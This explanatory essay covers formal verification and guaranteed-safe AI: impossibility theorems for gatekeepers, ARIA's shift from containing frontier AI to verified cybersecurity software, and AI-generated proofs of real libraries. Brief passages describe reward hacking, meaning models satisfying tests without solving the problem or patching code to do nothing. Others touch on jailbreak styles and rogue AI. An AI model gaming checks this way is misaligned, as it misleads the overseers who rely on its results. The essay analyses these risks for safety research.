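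A safety engineer can accept this result. "Safe" here means truthful, and the AI stays safe by declining to answer, much as a gatekeeper does by refusing whatever it can't verify. The AI loses some generality, which in the proof means failing to solve a puzzle about itself. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, though they suggest that self-referential questions may become less far-fetched as AI becomes more general. Such questions don't arise for the heated tank's checker, because it only compares a temperature with 47 degrees.

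Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies the gatekeeper. An AI submits programs, and the gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each may run, using evidence a machine can check. Suppose the rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it opens the safe, but no system of checkable evidence can clear every program that obeys the rule. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle was writing.

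A gatekeeper doesn't have to admit every safe program, though. Pérez-Acle proves that it can work if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must reject. Proof-carrying code takes this approach, as does the eBPF verifier, which admits small extension programs to the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe. Both reject some harmless programs, which makes them less useful but doesn't reduce safety.

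Pérez-Acle also tested how often the difficulty arises in practice, using 2.2 million randomly generated programs. About 1.6% broke the rule, and running each program for 128 steps caught every known violation. The hard cases were programs written to defeat a checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect hostile AI to write such programs, but a gatekeeper that admits only programs that come with a proof would refuse any that can't be proved safe.

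According to Pérez-Acle, the theorem applies to a real system only if the AI can submit code that expresses any computation, with no fixed limit on running time. The rule must also concern what the program does, not how its text looks, and every decision must rest on checkable evidence. The theorem doesn't apply to an AI that can only switch a heater on and off, because that AI can't submit such code.

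Because real computers are finite, these questions can be answered in principle, but answering them often takes too long. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs have a time limit, a checker that is always right must, in the worst case, run for about as long as that limit. Franco and Gershenson give a similar result for agents with limited memory. If a verifier can query an agent but can't read its description, it may have to check every situation the agent could be in. For an agent that remembers its last 20 results, each a digit from 0 to 9, that is about 10²⁰ situations, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion checks a second. Even with the description, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and no fast general method is known.

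Young describes a milder barrier in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proving that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. Solutions to such problems may take impossibly long to find but are quick to check. Gatekeepers rely on a similar difference when they leave the AI to find a proof and only check it themselves.

All of these are worst-case results about arbitrary programs or agents. The tank also has an enormous number of possible temperature histories, yet a short proof covers them all because someone chose a rule that was easy to prove. Omohundro gives this reply to Turing's theorem, and it works equally well here.

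Franco and Gershenson's result about approved tools is more useful for deciding what counts as bounded. If an operator restricts an agent to a list of safe tools but one of them is an interpreter, which runs any program it receives as data, the agent can use it to run a forbidden program. An AI that can only set the output of each generator in a power grid stays within a bounded domain, but it may not if the operator also lets it run scripts.

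The theorem closest to the critics' charge concerns AI that rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next rewrite. People may still be able to verify one fixed system at one moment. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is narrow by definition. The paper rejects the view of Melo and colleagues (2025) that restricting AI to finite programs guaranteed to halt would be enough, because a certificate for one configuration doesn't cover the configurations that later rewrites produce.

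The conclusion is too strong for systems that people design with this problem in mind. Suppose the tank's controller rewrites its heating schedule every night but can't touch the rule that keeps the heater off at 47 degrees or more. One proof covers every version of the controller, even though its behaviour keeps changing. A gatekeeper extends this idea, since the AI behind it can change completely while the checker and the specification stay fixed. Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code and boxing, and argues that each such method sacrifices freedom to self-modify, fast verification or an exact guarantee. That part of the argument holds, and it supports the critics' view that strong guarantees require limits on what a general AI may do.

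In June 2026, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced another result, which it described as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), the underlying paper, defines an AI system as aligned if it blocks the prompts that a policy marks as unacceptable and processes the rest, and as secure if it can withstand attacks meant to force it out of alignment. A checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. The theorem is that, for any checker, there is a true statement about an unacceptable prompt that the checker can never verify.

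The statement used in the proof, however, is that no program shorter than a certain length can output the prompt. That is a measure of how complex the text is, not of whether it is harmful. A filter can block a text without being able to prove that it is complex. For example, a filter that admits only the question "What time is it?" lets no harmful prompt through. So the proof doesn't establish NIST's broader conclusion that some prompt will always get past the rules.

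That conclusion is still plausible for chatbots, but for a more ordinary reason. A useful chatbot has to accept a huge variety of language, and people can disguise a request in more ways than anyone can list. Vassilev mentions poetry, role play, gradually escalating conversations, and words drawn with keyboard characters. Vassilev recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly, so that finding each new attack takes too many resources.

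Vassilev applies the results to any AI system containing undesirable information that people might extract by prompting. This includes most chatbots, which Ammann had already given up on proving safe, but not a heater controller that takes only temperature readings.

### Three meanings of "concession"

Critics who call the move to bounded domains a concession could mean that advocates now make a narrower claim, that they should see their work as less important, or that they have abandoned their original aim. The evidence for each of these charges is quite different.

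Advocates have narrowed the claim compared with its boldest versions. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted all highly capable AI to consist of proof-carrying code, while Ammann recommends work on electrical grids and supply chains. Some of the narrowing came early, as Dalrymple and colleagues included modest specifications in their 2024 scale. Even so, the word "guaranteed" now fits less well. One commenter on Ammann's post, who works on guaranteed safe AI, regards the approach as supplying a few layers of "Swiss cheese", an image from accident prevention in which every layer of defence has holes and safety comes from stacking several. The commenter wrote that this makes the name a misnomer. Another participant didn't recognise the description.

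A narrower claim can be just as important. To show that Ammann exaggerates the value of securing infrastructure, critics would need evidence that most of the danger lies outside the systems that engineers can secure. The impossibility theorems don't provide that evidence, because they concern what people can prove, not how an AI would cause harm.

Abandoning the original aim would mean giving up the plan to put powerful general-purpose AI behind gatekeepers, a plan Ammann was still defending in early 2025. Someone could drop that plan and still consider verified infrastructure urgent, and ARIA's changes of direction between 2024 and 2026 would be an example.

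## How the claims changed between 2023 and 2026

The advocates' earliest documents included both large claims about general AI and narrow applications such as power grids and supply chains, so the narrow applications were not a later fallback. By 2026, advocates had changed how they expected the narrow work to reduce the danger from general AI.

### Narrow applications in the early documents

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that anyone who wants to be sure an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must refuse to run any version without a proof that it meets those requirements. The same paper lists easier problems, including proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, securing blockchains and private messages, and protecting critical infrastructure. As an example of how dismal infrastructure security had been, they note that the code meant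 to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. They expected solving these easier problems to make AI safer straight away and to be a step towards proof-carrying AGI.

Dalrymple published the first thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, a £59m public research effort, in February 2024. He wanted the programme to end with a demonstration in "at least one narrow domain", and suggested balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials or allocating radio channels in 5G networks. The Next Web (2024) mentioned the grid, supply-chain and clinical-trial examples that April, so they date from early in the programme and were not added later to answer critics.

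Dalrymple also set conditions for choosing a domain. Its difficulty should come from having many moving parts, not from unsolved science, missing measurements or extreme sensitivity to starting conditions. Ammann's 2025 view that guarantees best suit well-understood, non-chaotic systems closely matches these conditions but is a more modest claim about the approach. Dalrymple was describing good candidates for an early demonstration, within the life of one programme, while Ammann was describing where the approach works best.

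Dalrymple's larger ambition in the 2024 thesis was that a demonstration would show the gatekeeper workflow could be a "viable, universal solution" for safeguarding many valuable uses of AI.

### The agreement the demonstrations were meant to support

Dalrymple's most hopeful plan was to create a scientific consensus on four points: developers could use frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) only inside systems with quantitative guarantees; those systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs well enough to make the remaining risk acceptable; getting there would take less than 15 years; and the systems would meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI could have produced. If rivals believed all this, he argued, they could agree to follow the path because it would be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them would gain by being the only one to leave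 it.

Whether waiting is better than racing depends partly on how long the wait is and how much each rival earns during it. Suppose, using made-up figures, that unconstrained AI would be worth 100 a year to each of two rivals for 50 years, but racing to build it might cause a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A rival that races gets 5,000 if there is no catastrophe. If both wait 15 years, earning 5 a year, and then earn the full 100 a year safely, each gets 3,575. Waiting is better if racing carries more than a 28.5% chance of catastrophe. If the wait is only five years, the threshold drops to 9.5%.

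But if one rival will race whatever happens, the other faces the danger whether it waits or not. It then does better by racing too, unless a second racer would add a lot of danger. Each side therefore has to believe that the other will wait.

In this plan, a verified grid controller was useful mainly as evidence that guaranteed systems work and make money. Most of the reduction in risk would come later, when rivals adopted the same method for their most capable AI. In a later revision of the thesis, ARIA added a section on international cooperation, with ideas such as joint working groups and coordinated funding.

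Dalrymple also expected some direct protection. The 2024 thesis refers to building up "large-scale civilisational resilience" against rogue AIs. Resilience was then one of two ways to reduce the risk, and by 2026 it had become the main one.

### The first application projects

One of the programme's three strands would build tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would adapt AI models to use those tools, and the third would apply the results. In August 2024 ARIA offered £5.4m to about ten teams for pilot projects in the applications strand. It planned to spend a further £8.2m or £8.4m (the call gives both figures) on two to four teams that would build working products. The stretch goal was for an operator to be using a safeguarded system in its real operations by 2028.

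The broad list of possible domains included railway signals, bioreactors for making vaccines, sewage works, construction schedules and personalised school curricula. It did not include verified software, although ARIA called it "highly suitable" for a simplified gatekeeper. ARIA's mission is to change what people think is possible, and it judged that the AI community already saw verified software as possible and valuable. It promised a separate call for that work.

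In 2024 ARIA deliberately chose physical systems over the domain where proofs were most established, even though physical systems are harder to model. This suggests that it was not retreating to easier problems.

Nine teams had joined by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team, SAGEflex, works on the electricity grid. Britain expects to add millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, and small changes in when they draw power could free up as much energy as several large power stations produce. Controlling so many devices centrally would be too complex, but in multi-agent reinforcement learning each device learns by trial and error to make local decisions that work well together. Grid operators haven't adopted the technique because nobody can guarantee that it is safe, so the team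 set out to write safety specifications, a series of test problems and software for comparing solutions.

Another Oxford team applies probabilistic models to AI that runs business processes. In a project on drug supply chains, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models, according to ARIA's programme page.

ARIA asked these pilot teams to draft models and specifications by hand, gather data and find out what customers needed. It left proving a controller safe and installing it to the later phase. The pilots can therefore show that operators want guarantees, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can write a sound and useful model of a national grid.

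### The cancelled laboratory

In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single £18m grant to run the whole machine-learning strand. It described a "secure production facility" that would contain frontier AI and use it to produce "narrower AI applications" with mathematical guarantees. This was the part of the programme closest to Ammann's picture of a dangerous general AI doing narrow jobs behind a gatekeeper.

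The host had to be a British non-profit with world-class computer security, and at least £3.6m had to come from other funders. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up or partnering in a separate non-profit. Dalrymple had given the reason for such caution in the first thesis, where he warned that success in this strand would make AI less prone to accidents but also easier to misuse.

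ARIA never awarded the grant. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon gain most of the abilities the new body was meant to develop. He told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. The £18m went to the tools strand instead. ARIA (2025) had earlier offered £14.2m for part of that strand.

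At the same time, Dalrymple widened the purpose of the tools from checking the control of physical systems to also checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. He gave two reasons for favouring information technology. The first is that feedback comes much faster there than in physical engineering, which matters if AI will change society sooner than expected. The second is that people will need tools to oversee AI's work as it takes on longer research tasks.

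He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the tools. When a company rewards a model for writing code that passes tests, the model can learn to satisfy the tests without solving the problem. This is harder to do with a proof checker, which covers every case.

Dalrymple's stated reason concerns who should do the machine learning, not whether guarantees are possible. This reason makes sense for proof search, where commercial models were improving quickly. But the cancelled strand also included training AI to help scientists write world models. Dickson had argued that writing these models was the harder part and that help with it might come too late. By stopping the strand, ARIA relied on commercial developers to supply that ability too. It also gave up its plan for a public-interest laboratory to keep the AI contained.

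### The turn to cybersecurity

In early 2026 ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase for physical applications. It allowed the pilots to finish, and a few teams that had made exceptional progress might get extensions. ARIA said it had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan allowed for the possibility that developers would keep the most dangerous models from the public, but ARIA concluded that rapid progress had falsified this hypothesis. A safer way to deploy AI does little to stop an attacker who can get a dangerous model.

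In April 2026 Dalrymple announced that he was stepping down as director. He became a technical adviser to the programme, and Ammann, who had been running it with him, took over.

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. Ammann still names grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials as uses for the tools, and describes controllers with a runtime monitor and a backup. But the gatekeeper, which was central to the 2024 thesis, appears mainly in the explanation of what has changed.

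Cybersecurity was the first domain, and on 20 May ARIA opened a £20m call for teams to build important software components and prove their main security properties, using AI to do much of the work. In each eight-week cycle, the teams build and verify for six weeks. A separate team of attackers who have watched the whole process then spends a week trying to break the result, and everyone spends the last week choosing a harder target. The attackers are included because the specification may omit a real line of attack.

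The call's main argument is about pure cyber attacks, in which the attacker only sends data to running code and doesn't deceive people, exploit misconfiguration or touch the equipment. Attackers currently have the advantage because defenders must secure every way in. ARIA argues that this advantage results from how people build software and isn't inevitable. If engineers can specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, attackers have no unintended behaviour to exploit.

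ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave 60 to 70% of the cost to be reduced by other defences, such as training staff to recognise fraudulent messages. The estimate covers recent attacks, mostly by people, and AI could raise or lower the share that is purely cyber.

Ammann argues for urgency in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI models had begun to find serious bugs that experts had missed for decades. Defenders who use the same models also have to install each fix without interrupting services, and many already have a backlog of fixes. Ammann concedes that formal methods have not yet proved useful at scale across the software industry.

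By November 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22m, more than two and a half times what it had once planned to spend on the second phase of physical applications. The programme had left out verified software in 2024 but now made it the first priority. ARIA still thought such software was possible, and was now asking whether AI could make it cheap enough to use widely.

### Dalrymple's account of what failed

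Dalrymple explains the change more fully in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He says that in all his work from 2022 to 2025, he assumed researchers would develop a safe method for using AI and international coordination would then make everyone with enough computing power follow it or an equivalent. He still believes in the method but no longer thinks the coordination is feasible.

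His main evidence is a Reuters report from late 2025 about a Chinese crash programme to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Dalrymple doesn't claim to know whether the programme will succeed. He argues only that China's leaders have good reason to think it might, which gives them less reason to accept a slowdown. In the example of the two rivals, this is the case where one expects the other to race.

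He adds that coordination would be easy if everyone believed racing carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, but perceived risk has been falling since about 2024. His own estimate of the chance that AI leads to disaster fell from over 70% in 2022 to under 5%. With a risk that low, neither rival would accept even the five-year wait.

In 2022 Dalrymple predicted that the method would take five to ten years, which meant 2027 at the earliest. He now says it would have had to be ready already to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence. When he gave the interview, the programme's work on large world models was still theoretical, and nobody could yet try out its tools. ARIA had funded 22 theory projects, listed on its programme page, to produce a common mathematical language for models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple expected a document of several hundred pages in September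 2026 and useful tools by the end of 2027.

So the coordination he describes would have needed agreement on a method that didn't yet exist. This makes it hard to separate the political failure from the technical one. If the tools had been ready in 2024, developers might have had something specific to agree on, but they would still have had an incentive to race.

Dalrymple still thinks the method is technically feasible for narrow uses where people can reliably check the specification. Like Ammann, he would accept only provably unique answers from a contained AI. To specify a protective mask, for example, people would set the cost, weight and filtering efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules about things like smoothness until only one design qualified. He accepts that most of the economy doesn't consist of problems like this.

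Dalrymple also sees a new use for proof tools. He now expects many AI systems to be aligned, meaning that they have good aims, and some to be rogue. Aligned systems could band together against rogue ones, but only if they could prove things to each other. Suppose one AI writes a firewall and offers it to another. The second can't tell from a friendly message whether the first is aligned, but it can check a proof that the firewall never lets an unauthorised command through, and then install the firewall without having to trust the first.

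This is a large change from Dalrymple's original view that AI was like uranium, useful but unsafe outside a containment vessel. The coalition works only if aligned systems are common and powerful. His confidence that they will be comes largely from long conversations with successive models, and he admits that he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else. A proof about a firewall can't provide that evidence, because it establishes nothing about the aims of the AI that wrote it.

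ARIA's cybersecurity work doesn't depend on this optimism, because the firewall's proof would hold even if a rogue AI had written it. Ammann is also more cautious about alignment, and her thesis leaves open whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.

Dalrymple thinks the United States and China could still coordinate on a smaller scale by agreeing to restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations, because both could go on racing while keeping the models from criminals and terrorists. Such an agreement wouldn't require anyone to adopt a gatekeeper.

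### How the reasons compare with the critics'

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubted that anyone could write models of the physical world that were both sound and useful. ARIA gave different reasons for changing course. It said that AI had progressed too fast, that dangerous models had become openly available and that international agreement looked unlikely. As a funder explaining its own change of plan, ARIA had some incentive to blame outside events, but Dalrymple gave much the same explanation after leaving as director.

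That doesn't show the critics were wrong, because ARIA cancelled the phase that would have tested their prediction. Nobody in the programme had yet tried to put a proven controller into service on a grid or in a supply chain. The critics' technical objection is as unresolved as it was in 2024.

Some of ARIA's reasons are close to the critics'. In its statement about openly available models, ARIA concedes part of Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about closed domains, since a gatekeeper has no effect on an AI that runs without one. Dalrymple's preference for software, where feedback is faster, also fits Dickson's view that modelling physical systems is the slow part. In her letter, Ammann says it is "genuinely hard" to get specifications right for a real system at scale.

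The record supports the charge that advocates now make a narrower claim, but they didn't narrow it by changing the subject from general AI to power grids. In 2024 Dalrymple hoped that guarantees would govern how every major developer used its most powerful AI. By 2026 Ammann hoped that they would protect particular systems from whatever AI other people were running. The later aim is much closer to Omohundro's approach.

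Little evidence supports the claim that advocates should see the narrower work as less important. ARIA increased its spending on applications because it thought attacks were becoming cheaper and more common. This suggests that ARIA believes verified software is valuable, but critics can still argue that most of the danger lies elsewhere.

ARIA gave up on reaching an early worldwide consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers, and it cancelled the laboratory that would have built the first contained system. It kept its other original aim, which was to use AI to produce things people can check even if they don't fully trust the AI.

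## Verified software: cost, scale and failures

ARIA's turn to cybersecurity will succeed only if AI makes software cheap to verify and verified software withstands attack. For a long time, the main obstacle was the cost of verification.

### What a proof used to cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. An attacker who finds a bug in a microkernel can often take over the whole machine. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a proof that seL4's C code does what its specification requires for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C, the proof at 200,000 lines and the effort at 20 person-years. ARIA gives 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, including about 600 lines of assembly code.

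The team verified about 435 lines of C per person-year, using the lower estimate of effort. At that rate, verifying the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines, would take about 70,000 person-years. That figure is probably too low, because proof effort has tended to grow faster than the size of the system.

A proof about C code also applies to the machine code only if the compiler translates the C correctly. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program does. It took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. People write proofs in Coq, and a small program checks every step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale software verification.

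In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other C compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. CompCert had a few, in parts that its proof didn't cover at the time. The researchers found no mistranslation in the verified part after about six years of processor time.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had professional attackers test verified software on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. At the start, the attackers could have taken them over without much trouble. Engineers then rebuilt the software to run on seL4, which kept the components separate. Many of those components, including the helicopter's camera software, had no proof of their own.

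The attackers had six weeks and more access than a real intruder could expect, including control of the compartment that ran the camera, but they couldn't break out of it to reach the flight controls. In a 2017 test flight with a safety pilot on board, hostile code attacked the helicopter's mission computer from the camera software and from an infected USB stick. It compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

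ARIA cites HACMS as its most famous evidence that verified systems can withstand serious attack. seL4's proof assumes that the hardware and configuration are correct. The attackers could have exploited a mistake in either, so their failure is some evidence that those were sound too. But the attackers were people using the tools of the time, and AI models have since become very good at finding such mistakes.

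### Turning tests into theorems

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) expected AI to change the economics of verification, partly because a proof checker would reject any invalid proof a language model produced.

In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark for "vericoding", in which a model must write a program and prove that it meets a formal specification. The benchmark contained 12,504 specifications. According to ARIA, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in the proof assistant Lean. Dafny leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, which probably explains some of the gap. A year later, these scores no longer gave a good indication of what AI could do.

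In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the result as an answer to AI that can now easily find and exploit bugs.

The team avoided writing specifications, which Dickson had called the harder part, by reusing fuzzing tests that the libraries' developers had already written. Fuzzing means running a program on random inputs and watching for crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source projects. The developers supply a harness, a short program that passes a string of bytes to the library. A fuzzer runs the harness on as many strings as it can. The team set out to prove that no string could make the harness crash.

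In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) first compile the library and its harness into one executable for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. For C and C++ code, they add run-time checks that stop the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't, an error that might otherwise corrupt data silently. Software then combines the executable with Theorem's formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the entire statement to be proved. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.

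Each finished proof covers every input smaller than 64 MB. It shows that the program ends normally, with no memory error or failed check, whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever it places the program in memory. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. One kind compresses the input, decompresses it and fails if the result differs from the original, so a proof about that harness also shows that the library recovers the original data.

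If the library has a bug that the harness can reach, the statement is false, so it cannot be proved. Claude then patches the library, the software generates a new statement about the patched version, and Claude tries to prove it. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try.

Patching also gives the AI an easy way to cheat, because it can stop a program from crashing by making it do nothing. The team therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every change. A proof about a patched library also doesn't protect people still running the old version.

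The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). The team proved 239 harnesses, and Lim and colleagues report 600,000 lines for a typical proof, which gives a roughly consistent total of 143 million. The work took a few weeks. At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years.

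That comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, while most of the library proofs rule out crashes and little else. Proofs about machine code are also long, and there is little pressure on an AI to keep them short. The computing costs money too. Lim and colleagues say that, among other reductions, proofs must take fewer tokens (the chunks of text that AI models process) to generate before verification becomes as routine as fuzzing. They also want a way to reuse proofs when many libraries depend on the same code.

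The 239 harnesses are also only the ones with successful proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic is publishing the proofs for libraries that needed no changes and the specifications of targets it couldn't prove, and has invited others to check the work.

### What a borrowed specification misses

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, think the team saved effort in the wrong place. A harness usually calls the library's functions in a fixed order, but other programs will call them in different orders.

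They illustrate this with a small library that lets a program open a block of data, read it in pieces and close it. The library records how far the program has read. It should limit each read to the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly uses the size of the whole block as the limit. The harness opens the block, reads once and closes it. On the first read the whole block remains, so the mistake has no effect and a proof that this harness never crashes would be correct.

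Now another program opens a 64-byte block and twice requests 40 bytes from it. Only 24 bytes are left the second time, but because 40 is less than 64, the library still copies 40 bytes. It runs 16 bytes past the end of the block, into memory that might hold private data.

This example shows how little "verified" can mean when the specification comes from a test written for another purpose. Lim and colleagues made the library up, so it isn't evidence that any of the 123 has such a bug.

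Lim and colleagues address this with a harness that reads its input as a list of instructions, such as open, read 40, read 40, close. A proof that the harness never crashes on any input therefore covers every order of calls. The harness has to reject illegal orders, such as reading before opening, because otherwise a caller's mistake could crash it and make the theorem false even if the library had no bugs. AI agents worked out the legal orders from each library's code and documentation, wrote them as formulas in temporal logic (a notation for specifying which events may come before or after others), and built the harness to match. The researchers checked the results by hand.

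They have published harnesses of this kind for 29 libraries as challenges for others to prove. These proofs will be harder because the prover must handle sequences of calls of any length, and the state each call leaves for the next.

People who do verification for a living make the same complaint. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked a model to formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them doesn't settle whether the rest of the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this expertise, but Dickson, who had nothing to sell, said much the same in 2024. Dickson seems to have been right, at least for software, about which part would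 remain hard, though AI agents are already drafting specifications that people can check.

### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind tried a much more ambitious specification when it used its AlphaProof Code system on libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app. A guarantee that libsignal never crashes would be inadequate, because a messaging program can run smoothly and still leak its keys.

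*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of properties that matter to users of encrypted messengers. One is forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals the current keys can't read old messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after a theft, once the two devices have exchanged fresh keys. The proofs also cover authentication and the secrecy of the handshake in which two devices first agree on keys.

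An AI agent drafts the specification in Lean under human guidance, and other agents then search for proofs on their own. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification. The proofs are about machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set used in most phones, and they apply to libsignal's code without modification. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that nobody had previously connected guarantees about a protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

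The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. (The announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives "over three million".) People don't need to read the proof, but they must trust about 26,000 other lines, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. The trusted lines are still almost three times the length of seL4, and some mistakes in them could make the guarantee worthless.

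The guarantee also covers much less than the whole app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the verified program is a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, so it leaves out much of libsignal. Some of the proofs assume the encryption is unbreakable and look for flaws in how the messages fit together. Others allow for attackers who try to break the encryption, but must assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. Neither kind of proof protects a user whose unlocked phone is in someone else's hands.

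### Failures outside the proof

Verified programs do fail, usually because of a flaw in the trusted base. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or caused wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, for example where a program exchanged data with the network or the disk. They found no bugs in the protocols the proofs mainly covered.

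*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more recent case. Fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, revealed a buffer overflow, a classic security hole in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. The proof about zlib didn't cover the runtime, much as the midpoint proof didn't cover 32-bit arithmetic. Because all compiled Lean programs share this code, one bug in it could undermine many proofs at once.

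It can be hard to agree on where the verified part ends. In February 2026 the security consultancy Symbolic Software reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that advertises high-assurance code. In its *Cryspen Series* (2026), the consultancy accuses Cryspen of blocking its account and closing its proposed fixes, and says that Cryspen accused it of bad faith. This is only Symbolic Software's account of the dispute. Cryspen's published reply discussed the strengths and limits of formal verification. Customers who had bought "verified" code would have wanted to know about those limits earlier.

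The machine modeled in a proof can also differ from the one people use. Anthropic's proofs concern single-threaded RISC-V programs, each built as one self-contained file with a small C library called musl. Anthropic notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Claude fixed the bugs in the source code, so they are gone on every machine, but the proofs don't carry over because a different compiler and C library produce different machine code.

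*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives an idea of how much harder the usual setting is. In musl on RISC-V, the function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions with four branches. The version that glibc picks for the processor in Leip's tests takes 316 instructions with 45 jumps. Leip and colleagues started in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a proof covering a complete run of an x86 program with glibc.

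That is fast, but the theorem assumes a particular processor, an operating system that doesn't refuse requests for memory, and no outside interference with the program. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, as long as it does nothing forbidden before crashing. Each condition is reasonable, but anyone relying on the proof has to make sure they all hold. Leip's model, like Anthropic's, covers only single-threaded programs, while browsers and servers usually run many threads. The formal rules for how threads share memory on modern processors are still a research topic.

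Some important properties, such as timing, don't fit the usual specifications. If a program takes slightly longer to reject a password whose first letter is right, an attacker can guess the password one letter at a time, even though every answer the program gives is correct. For this reason, the method described in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which uses AI agents to produce security software, includes separate timing checks. It also tests the software on published cases with known answers and against independent programs such as OpenSSL. The last test matters because two programs can each match their own specification and still fail to work together.

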